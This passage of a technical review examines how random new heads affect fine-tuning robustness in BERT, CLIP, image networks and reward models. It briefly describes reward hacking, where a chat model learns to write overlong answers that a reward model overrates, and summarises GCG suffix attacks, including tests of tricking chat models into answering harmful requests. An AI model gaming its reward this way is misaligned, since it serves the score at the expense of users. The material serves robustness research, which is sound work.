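They restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. Over 25 runs, the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points on RTE, from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC and from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA. Average accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% to 67.3%. All of these runs still began with a random head, so a random head doesn't make fine-tuning unstable by itself. Dodge and colleagues used the optimiser without the correction, and much of the variation they measured might disappear if it were restored.

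Some variation between runs remains after the remedy. On RTE, successful runs with almost no training error still differed noticeably in validation accuracy, much as the copies of BERT differed on HANS. Instability between runs is also a separate problem from brittleness under attack. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in BERT-base, so failed runs can't explain why BERT-base with a new head loses more than half its accuracy when attacked with TextFooler.

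### Replacing pretrained layers with random ones

If random weights near the output damage a model, adding more of them should make it worse. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* reports fine-tuning all of BERT-large with the corrected optimiser after giving random weights to its dense pooler layer and to between one and six of its top layers. A single layer of BERT-large has about 12.6 million weights, some 6,000 times as many as the new output layer.

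The table gives average test scores over 20 runs, with standard deviations in brackets. "1k" means that the model learned from 1,000 examples.

| Task | Standard, 3 passes | Random top layers, 3 passes | Standard, longer training | Random top layers, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 (2.5) | 72.6 (1.6) | 72.3 (1.9) | 73.1 (1.3) |
| MRPC | 90.8 (1.3) | 91.4 (0.8) | 90.5 (1.5) | 91.0 (0.4) |
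| CoLA | 63.0 (1.5) | 63.9 (1.9) | 62.4 (1.7) | 61.9 (2.3) |
| SST-2, 1k | 89.7 (1.5) | 90.8 (0.4) | 90.9 (0.5) | 91.2 (0.5) |
| MNLI, 1k | 52.2 (4.2) | 66.4 (0.6) | 67.5 (1.1) | 68.8 (0.5) |

With three passes, random top layers improved the average on every task the researchers tried, and usually reduced the variation between runs. Longer training removed much of the advantage. The researchers chose the number of random layers on validation data, which favours the method slightly, but not enough to explain the 14-point gain on MNLI.

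They suggest that BERT's top layers are too specialised in the pretraining task to be a good starting point for another. Their measurements fit this, since the lower layers' weights changed less during fine-tuning than in the standard model when one to three layers started from random weights. When ten layers did, the bottom layers' weights changed more. Discarding pretrained layers therefore seems to help the rest of the network only up to a point, beyond which it begins to disturb it.

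Randomising BERT's pooler alone helped, which supports the idea that prompts help BERT partly by bypassing a pooler that suits new tasks badly. In RoBERTa, however, a pretrained dense layer did better under attack than a random one. That layer came from the language-model head, whereas BERT's pooler was trained on next-sentence prediction, so what a layer learned may matter more than whether it is random.

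*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes giving random weights to one of BERT's 12 layers at a time before fine-tuning. This hardly changed scores after fine-tuning, except for the first layer on CoLA.

These results rule out the simplest form of the random-head hypothesis, in which more random weights near the output always mean more damage. Kumar and colleagues' version could still be true, since it requires good pretrained features beneath the head and predicts errors only on data unlike the training data. All the scores in the table come from ordinary test sets, and nobody tested these models with adversarial attacks. A network with random top layers could be both more accurate and easier to fool, and attacking one with TextFooler would be an easy way to check.

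### Longer pretraining and sensitivity to the starting point

A new head's random weights are one small change to a network's starting point. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes affect where training ends in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two copies of a network, slightly altered the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured how much the loss rose along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, or barrier, means that the copies ended in different basins.

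In an image network trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. Pretrained networks tolerated much larger changes. In the small image networks, the starting point of fine-tuning mattered less as pretraining got longer.

Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, RTE and the question-answering task QNLI, the version pretrained longest had the highest barriers. OLMo, a next-word model, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that the models had fitted the pretraining data too closely, but did not test this.

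This means that the effect of a random head may depend on how long the model beneath it was pretrained. RoBERTa was pretrained on far more text than BERT, so the same random head could affect them differently. The measurements concern changes to weights, though, and a model can be sensitive to its starting weights without being sensitive to synonym swaps in its input.

### The same head with two losses

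CLIP, the image model that learned from captions, allows a cleaner test of the objective than language models do. It has one network for images and another for text, each of which outputs a vector. In a batch of pictures with vectors *f*ᵢ and captions with vectors *g*ᵢ, pretraining minimises the sum over *i* of

−log( exp(*f*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ) ) − log( exp(*f*ᵢ · *g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ · *g*ᵢ) )

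In this contrastive loss, the left term rewards the model for picking the correct caption for each picture, and the right term rewards it for picking the correct picture for each caption. Ordinary classification uses only a version of the left term, with classes in place of captions.

*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and fine-tuned CLIP on the contrastive loss. It compared this with LP-FT and with ordinary fine-tuning on the classification loss. The ordinary fine-tuning started with the text vectors of the class names as its head, not random weights, and these vectors already classify 68.3% of ImageNet correctly. The table gives scores in percent. The score for satellite images is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate, and the score for wildlife photographs weights all species equally.

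| Method | Starting head | ImageNet | ImageNet, five shifted sets | Wildlife, new cameras | Satellite, new times and places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | class names | 81.4 | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | linear probe | 81.8 | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| Contrastive loss | class names | 82.6 | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |

On the shifted versions of ImageNet, changing only the starting head raised accuracy by 5.7 points, and changing the loss raised it by 5.4. Neither starting head was random, so the gain from LP-FT must come from using a head that suits the task better. The probed head classified 79.9% of ImageNet correctly before any fine-tuning of the network. The gain supports the theory that a wrong head causes the harm, regardless of why it is wrong. The contrastive loss reached nearly the same accuracy from the less accurate head, so a better starting head isn't the only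 remedy.

The methods differed little on the other two datasets. Averaged over all seven shifted sets, five of which belong to ImageNet, the contrastive loss beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points and tied with LP-FT. It beat LP-FT, by 1.3 points, only when the researchers averaged each fine-tuned network's weights with those of the original CLIP.

Fine-tuning on the contrastive loss also updates the text network, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves out. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a control that started from the same weights, updated both the image and text networks, and used the same captions, but minimised the classification loss. This control comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective than any of the text experiments. On the wildlife photographs, it scored 2 points lower than the contrastive loss on images from familiar cameras and 0.6 points lower on images from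 new ones. The 0.6-point difference is too small to count because the contrastive score was uncertain by 1.2 points. On ImageNet, the control did much worse than the contrastive loss, although the paper shows this only in a plot.

Other controls support the same conclusion. Freezing the text network while keeping the contrastive loss lowered scores by 2.5 points on familiar cameras and 1.3 on new ones, so the loss alone isn't sufficient. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet, which rules out varied wording as the cause.

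The contrastive loss appears to make a mistake on tasks with few classes. In a batch of 256 pictures with two labels, about half the pictures share any given caption, yet the loss treats all but one of them as mismatches. In a control experiment, correcting this lowered accuracy on a two-class medical dataset by 1.3 points. Goyal and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the fine-tuning loss has to match the pretraining loss exactly. A single result on one dataset is weak evidence for that, and they admit that they don't know why the pretraining loss works so well.

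### A head trained under attack

Those experiments tested models on shifted data. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether the starting head affects robustness to an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. The attack, PGD, takes ten small steps in the direction that raises the error most and changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

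The experiment applied LP-FT to an image network that had learned to resist adversarial attacks during pretraining, using attacked images in both stages. The comparison model had the same adversarial fine-tuning but started from a random head. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary images: random head | Ordinary images: probed head | Attacked images: random head | Attacked images: probed head |
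|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 35.6 | 37.4 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 77.4 | 83.8 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 70.8 | 74.3 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.9 | 91.6 | 24.8 | 45.6 |
| Average | 76.3 | 84.0 | 40.0 | 46.3 |

The probed head raised robust accuracy on all five datasets, by 6.2 points on average. On three of the datasets, it also raised average robust accuracy from 48.3% to 57.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, run with a smaller limit.

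Two thirds of the average gain under PGD came from Stanford Dogs. Without that dataset, the average gain is 2.6 points. On Stanford Dogs, the linear probe scored 91.6% on ordinary images and 45.5% on attacked ones with the network still frozen, and fine-tuning the whole network afterwards changed almost nothing. The better starting head therefore helped there mainly because it left little for fine-tuning to change.

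The probed head also raised ordinary accuracy, by 7.7 points on average, so robust accuracy overstates how much harder the models became to fool. The attack success rate, calculated from the averages, fell only from 47.5% to 44.9%.

The gain was much smaller when most of the network stayed frozen. The probed head added 2.2 points of robust accuracy with LoRA and less than one point with two other methods that train few weights. The feature distortion hypothesis predicts this, because a bad starting head distorts the features less when the network can hardly change.

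Hua and colleagues also tried a head trained by ordinary linear probing, without attacked images. It reached 59.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the random head, and 52.9% on Caltech256, a little over half of the gain from a head trained on attacked images. Part of the improvement therefore comes from training the head at all, and the rest comes from training it under attack. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a one-step attack prepares the head about as well as a multi-step attack on Stanford Dogs.

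All of this depends on the network having robust features to begin with. When Hua and colleagues started from a network with standard pretraining, linear probing gave less than 5% accuracy on attacked images from both datasets they tested. On Caltech256, none of the methods that train few weights exceeded 20%, and training all the weights did best. CLIP was no better a starting point than the standard network, despite its much larger pretraining set.

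They also measured how ordinary fine-tuning, without attacked images, affects a robust network. On Caltech256, linear probing kept at least 20 points more robust accuracy than any other method, with similar ordinary accuracy. When they fine-tuned all the weights on attacked images, they attributed 99% of the final robustness to that training, which means that ordinary fine-tuning had kept almost none of the robustness from pretraining. The head started with random weights in these runs. Repeating the ordinary fine-tuning with a head first trained by linear probing would show how much of the loss a random head causes.

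### When robustness disappears

If the random head's first, partly arbitrary corrections caused most of the damage, a model should lose robustness early in fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked robustness step by step in 231 image models, using seven fine-tuning methods and a network with standard pretraining.

On Caltech256, accuracy under a very weak PGD attack rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell steadily to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to around 90%. Accuracy under attack was low at first because a model whose head is still near its random start classifies few images correctly, attacked or not. The new head is a less likely cause of the later fall, because by then the model already classified most images correctly, and it kept losing robustness as it fitted the training data more closely. Li and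 colleagues think it was learning features that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to disturb.

They report this rise and fall for all seven methods. One of them is linear probing, which never changes the pretrained features, so distorted features can't be the whole explanation. A random head could still have started the later decline, but testing that would require a comparison with runs that start from a head trained by linear probing.

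Accuracy on shifted images rose and then levelled off, with no comparable decline. Linear probing did worst, at 61% on average, and training all the weights did best, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had found the reverse in 2022, with other networks and other shifts. The advantage of leaving features unchanged seems to depend on how well they already suit the task, as with RoBERTa's CLS vector.

### From images back to text

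In the image experiments, a better starting head and the use of the pretraining loss each improved results when the other was held fixed, so both mechanisms can operate in a real network. It is much less certain how strongly either one affects a text classifier.

Pretraining is the largest obstacle to applying Hua and colleagues' result to language models. Their attack-resistant head was attached to a network that was trained on attacked images throughout pretraining. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 had no comparable training on attacked text, so a better head may have little robustness to preserve, as the poor results of Yang and Liu's frozen GPT-2 suggest. Attacks also differ between the two fields because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts.

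Prompt fine-tuning is only loosely analogous to fine-tuning with the contrastive loss, because it usually scores only the candidate answers. In that respect it resembles the control in which Goyal and colleagues kept the captions but changed the loss, which did worse than the contrastive loss. Their results therefore suggest that prompts don't match pretraining closely enough to bring the full benefit of matching it, if there is one.

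A text version of that control would be simple to build. Two copies of RoBERTa would start from the same language-model head and read the same single template. One would be trained to choose between "great" and "terrible", and the other to score the whole vocabulary at the blank and predict hidden words elsewhere in the review, as in pretraining. Attacking both would test the effect of the objective with the head held constant, which none of the text experiments described so far has done.

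Recent work on language models at least shows that fine-tuning can cause damage without a new head or a new form of task. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained next-word models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one version, the models trained on general web text, then text about music, then text about chemistry. The output head stayed the same throughout, but the chemistry stage still made the models worse at predicting text about music.

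How much the models forgot depended on earlier training. When Feng and colleagues mixed some of the music text into the first stage, the models were no better at music after the second stage, but they forgot less of it after the third. Two models can therefore score the same on an ordinary test before fine-tuning and still forget different amounts afterward. The study measured how well models predict unaltered text, so it doesn't show whether knowledge that survives fine-tuning better would also survive a synonym attack.

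## Present-day large models with added heads: reward models and classifiers

Ordinary chat models generate answers with the head trained in pretraining, but developers still add new heads to large models to make text classifiers and the reward models that score a chat model's answers during training. Results from these models support only part of the case against new heads. A reward model does better on unfamiliar data if developers keep training it to generate text while they train its new head. But reusing the language-model head isn't safer in general, and one way of reusing it makes a reward model much less accurate when the wording changes.

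### How a reward model produces a score

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. In the most common design, the developer takes a chat model and replaces its language-model head with a scalar head, which has a single output. If the head is linear, the score is *r* = *u* · *h*, where *h* is the feature vector at the end of the response and *u* is a list of new weights. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The loss for each pair is

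−log *σ*(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

where *r*⁺ is the score of the preferred response, *r*⁻ is the score of the rejected one, and *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, they are 0.27 and 1.31. Accuracy is the share of new pairs that the model ranks correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

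Brittleness in a reward model matters a lot because the chat model is trained to raise the score that the reward model gives it. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, the chat model can learn to write long answers instead of good ones. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles an attack in which ordinary training finds the answers that the reward model overrates.

Developers can also get a score from the existing language-model head. A generative reward model writes a verdict on the responses, and *Reward Auditor* (2025) defines the model's score as the log-probability of the verdict token, such as "A" when response A is better. An implicit reward model's score is instead *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)), where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the model's probability of response *y* given prompt *x*, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, and *β* is a constant. A response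 scores highly if training has made it more probable.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a mismatch between the pretraining objective and the reward head's task as a weakness of scalar heads. It cites Kumar and colleagues, but their theorem is about heads whose initial weights are wrong and doesn't involve the pretraining objective. The two hypotheses are easy to confuse in this way.

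### A text-generation loss beside the new head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, started from the same theorem. They reasoned that a chat model's features come from training on varied text, that scoring responses is a different task, and that a random reward head could therefore cause feature distortion. Their design, GRM, keeps the language-model head and puts the reward head beside it, so that both read the same features. Training minimises

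(1 − *α*) *L*ᵣₑwₐᵣd + *α* *L*ₜₑₓₜ

where *L*ᵣₑwₐᵣd is the pairwise loss above. In the simplest version, *L*ₜₑₓₜ falls as the language-model head gives the preferred response a higher probability. The features must therefore stay useful for generating text while the new head learns to score it. The weight *α* is only 0.01, or 0.001 when the reward head is linear.

The table gives accuracy in percent after training on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are preference datasets that the models didn't train on.

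| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | New head, network frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | New head, network trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | New head and text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | New head, network frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | New head, network trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | New head and text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
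| 400,000 | New head, network frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | New head, network trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | New head and text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The text loss raised accuracy in all nine comparisons with the ordinary trained model. The average gain was 4 to 6 points on the two unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1 to 3 points on Unified-Feedback. Larger gains on unfamiliar data would be expected if the text loss protects general features.

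The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network gave better accuracy on familiar data than leaving it frozen, but accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 3.7 points lower. Yang, Ding and colleagues say that accuracy on unfamiliar data was generally worse, but on MT-Bench it was 0.1 points better. The frozen model also had a two-layer head while the trained one had a linear head, so these differences may not come from training the network alone. With 40,000 pairs or more, training the network helped on every dataset, and Yang, Ding and colleagues note that enough data can outweigh the distortion.

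GRM's reward head also starts out random. In the default version, the first of its two layers alone has 1,024 times as many weights as a linear head, so the gain can't come from having fewer random weights. The text loss could be limiting the damage that a random head does, but it could also help independently of the head by giving the model extra practice on good responses. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could start the reward head from a linear probe and see whether the text loss still helps as much.

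The GRM paper also tests a version with a linear head on RewardBench, a collection of tests covering chat, safety and reasoning. This makes the comparison with the ordinary model fairer. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the text loss raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 68.2% to 71.5% with 400,000. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it raised accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with the smaller training set and from 76.3% to 79.5% with the larger one. About 60% of Mistral's 10-point gain with the smaller set came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident scores, reached 79.7% on reasoning without the text loss, so much of the reasoning gain didn't depend on generating text.

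Another experiment tested resistance to reward hacking. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, stood in for human judgement. It labelled 20,000 pairs of responses, and the tested models were trained on those labels. Each tested model then picked the response it scored highest from up to 405 responses to a prompt. For the tested models built on Mistral, the stand-in scored GRM's choices at about 1.5 on average and the ordinary reward model's choices at about 0.5.

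GRM models remain easy to fool in some ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested whether eight reward models with scalar heads preferred a sound response to one altered to earn a high score. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%. In a category called hedge stripping, a 3-billion-parameter GRM model chose the sound response only 21.4% of the time, while an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model did so 40.0% of the time. Because the two models differ in size, it is impossible to tell whether the text loss played any part.

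### Rewards computed from word probabilities

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that implicit reward models were less robust than models with a new linear head when the wording of the responses changed. Both hypotheses suggest the opposite, because an implicit reward model has no new head, and raising the probability of a good response is close to what the model did in pretraining.

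They trained reward models from six chat models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 pairs of general chat responses or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions. The linear and implicit versions used the same data and pairwise loss, and training updated all the weights. They also tested a generative version, which reads the prompt and response followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as its score. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

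| Training data | Test data | New linear head | Implicit reward | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Chat | Chat, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

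For the second row, another language model paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. Razin and colleagues checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and judged that 39 kept the original meaning.

The linear head was 6.3 points more accurate than the implicit reward on reworded chat and 10.6 points more accurate on ordinary chat. Because the gap was larger on ordinary chat, the reworded-chat result doesn't by itself prove that implicit rewards are especially sensitive to wording. Razin and colleagues argue that new chat responses also differ from the training responses mainly in their wording. That is plausible, but if true, it makes the comparison harder to use as a test of their explanation.

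A flaw in one dataset complicates the seemingly more decisive maths results, in which the two methods were equally accurate on similar problems but 47 points apart on the maths part of RewardBench. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) found that RewardBench's correct maths solutions always put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The linear head's 98.8% may therefore overstate how well it judges maths.

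Implicit rewards did better by 10 points when the subject changed from chat to maths and code. Most of this lead came from the same flawed maths problems, on which the implicit reward scored 73.7% and the linear head 51.3%. On code, the implicit reward scored 83.0% and the linear head 75.4%. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit reward did better.

### Why rewording misleads an implicit reward

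In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues trained four models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, with preferred responses such as "A truthful reply is yes" and rejected ones such as "My judgement: no". They then tested the models on new phrases with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The linear head ranked all of these correctly. The implicit reward was perfect on the original phrases but right on only about 2% of the new ones, ranking nearly all of them backwards.

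To explain this, they followed a single training step with the network frozen, so that only the output layer changes. For a linear head, a step on one training pair changes the score of any other response *y* by

*η* *g* · (*h*(*y*) · *h*(*y*⁺) − *h*(*y*) · *h*(*y*⁻))

where *η* is the learning rate, *g* is larger the worse the model ranks the pair, and *h* is the feature vector of the prompt with each response. The words of a response affect its score only through *h*. If the network already represents "certainly" much like "yes", a step that raises the score of "yes" also raises the score of "certainly".

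An implicit reward behaves differently because the language-model head has a separate row of weights for each word. With one-word responses, the steps are:

1. Training to prefer "yes" to "no" changes the head's rows for those two words.
2. The rows for "certainly" and "nope" stay as they were, however similar their meanings are.
3. The difference between the scores of "certainly" and "nope" therefore never changes. It starts at zero, because the score measures change since the start of training, so the model can only guess between them.

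Razin and colleagues proved that in this case accuracy stays at exactly 50% for any pair of words missing from the training data, whatever the network's features. A linear head can rank such pairs correctly if the features are well organised.

Longer responses can push accuracy below 50%, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. Making "yes" more likely after "A truthful reply is" takes probability away from "certainly" at that point. The same thing happens at other points with similar feature vectors, perhaps including the one after "My response would be". In the simplest case, where two points have the same next-word probabilities *p*, the effect of training on word *a* on the score of word *b* is proportional to

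[1 if *a* = *b*, otherwise 0] − *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*) + Σ *p*(*v*)²

where the sum runs over all words *v*. Suppose that "yes" has probability 0.5, "certainly" 0.3 and "sure" 0.2, so the sum is 0.38. Training on "yes" then has an effect of +0.38 on "yes" itself and −0.42 on "certainly". For a rejected response the signs reverse, so pushing "no" down can push "nope" up. A good paraphrase loses and a bad one gains, which is the pattern in the experiment.

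The equations assume a frozen network, but the pattern also held in experiments where all the weights were trained. Razin and colleagues also ruled out the idea that implicit rewards fail because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise a route that visits every point in a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the linear head 98.0%, although the implicit model didn't produce a single correct route.

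These results are evidence against both a general rule that reusing the pretrained head is safer and the strongest form of the random-head hypothesis. In the small experiment, training the whole network with a new linear head left enough of its features intact to recognise every paraphrase, although telling agreement from disagreement is an easy task.

### Asking the model for a verdict

The model that answers "Yes" or "No" is the closest match to prompt fine-tuning because it keeps the pretrained head and adds a question to the input. Its score depends on one predicted word. Unlike an implicit reward, it does not score the words of the response, so a paraphrase can change its score only by changing the features. It ranked all the paraphrases in the small experiment correctly.

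The pretrained head was about as accurate as the linear head on reworded chat (66.6% and 66.5%) and 7 points less accurate on the second maths dataset. Rewording the chat lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points, compared with 8.7 for the linear head, but only because it was less accurate on ordinary chat. Its best result against the linear head was a 5.8-point lead on chat and code after maths training. Overall, the pretrained head had no consistent advantage. The two models used different losses, and the one with the pretrained head used settings chosen for the linear head, so better tuning might change small differences. Yang, Zheng and colleagues likewise found almost no gap between heads under attack in OPT models with at least 1.3 billion parameters.

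Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on finished reward models, seven with scalar heads and three generative ones. They altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in computer code. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for both kinds of model, in many cases to below 50%. The scalar model that ranked first on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. The models differed in size and training data, and two of the three generative ones had 70 billion parameters. These differences could hide a modest effect of the head, but a large general advantage for generative models would probably have been visible.

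They then made a reward model more robust without changing the type of head. For each training response *y* with a human rating *s*, they added a paraphrase *y*′ and minimised

(*r*(*y*) − *s*)² + *α* (*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′))²

The second part penalises the model for giving the two versions different scores. The table compares this method with ordinary training by accuracy, in percent, averaged over the 28 changes where they apply.

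| Test | Original: ordinary training | Original: with penalty | Altered: ordinary training | Altered: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in all four categories, and it also helped with changes the model had never trained on. Accuracy on altered text rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories but fell on safety, and accuracy on the original data also fell. Some of the brittleness therefore comes from what the training data leave out, and a developer can reduce it while keeping a scalar head.

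Newer comparisons don't settle which kind of reward model is better. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one ranked responses much more accurately but brought only marginal gains when its score was used to train a chat model. The suggested reason is that a scalar head is trained to output a score directly, while the generative model is trained to pick a winner and its score is derived from the probability of that verdict.

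*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a case that favours the generative design. A chat model trained against a scalar reward model began to write at uncontrolled length because longer answers scored better. Training against a generative reward model produced steady progress. The two reward models differed in more than their heads, so this case can't show that the head was responsible.

### Classifiers of many sizes

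A new head still has practical advantages for text classification. Kasa and colleagues found that among very small, single-layer networks, only the classifier with a linear head kept improving with more training data. A new head also avoids the separate pass per class that a next-word classifier needs when it scores the text under each possible label. But among the study's 12-layer networks, next-word and diffusion classifiers did better than the linear head when labelled data were scarce. These networks had no pretraining, so the study can't show whether a new head damages pretrained features.

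For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) started from pretrained next-word models in two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They replaced each language-model head with a randomly initialised classification head and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples. Removing the old head cut the smallest Pythia model from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million. The largest Pythia classifier had 11.6 billion parameters, and the largest Qwen classifier had about 14 billion.

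The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews and judging whether a chat response was harmless. The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens and adds them to the end of a text. This leaves the original text unchanged, so the right answer almost always stays the same.

Larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. The Qwen models' robustness varied less with size, and the larger ones had no advantage on spam.

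Adversarial training was much more dependable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to create 200 new examples, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

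Training against GCG also helped against some other attacks, including BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its added text one token at a time. When the attacker inserted tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model resisted tokens placed at the beginning. For any one model, the attacker gained the advantage if both sides doubled their computation, but this advantage shrank as models grew.

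All of these classifiers had new heads, so the study shows what further training can repair but can't tell us how much of the original brittleness came from the head. Its only test of models that answer in words measured whether Qwen chat models could be tricked into answering harmful requests, and larger ones resisted better. This test can't isolate the head's effect either, because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already had safety training, and because refusing a request is a different task from labelling a text.

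A matched test would fine-tune the same Pythia models to answer "positive" or "negative" through their original output heads, then run the same attack on the same film reviews. Testing all ten available model sizes could also show whether the gap between heads closes as models grow, as it did in the OPT experiments.
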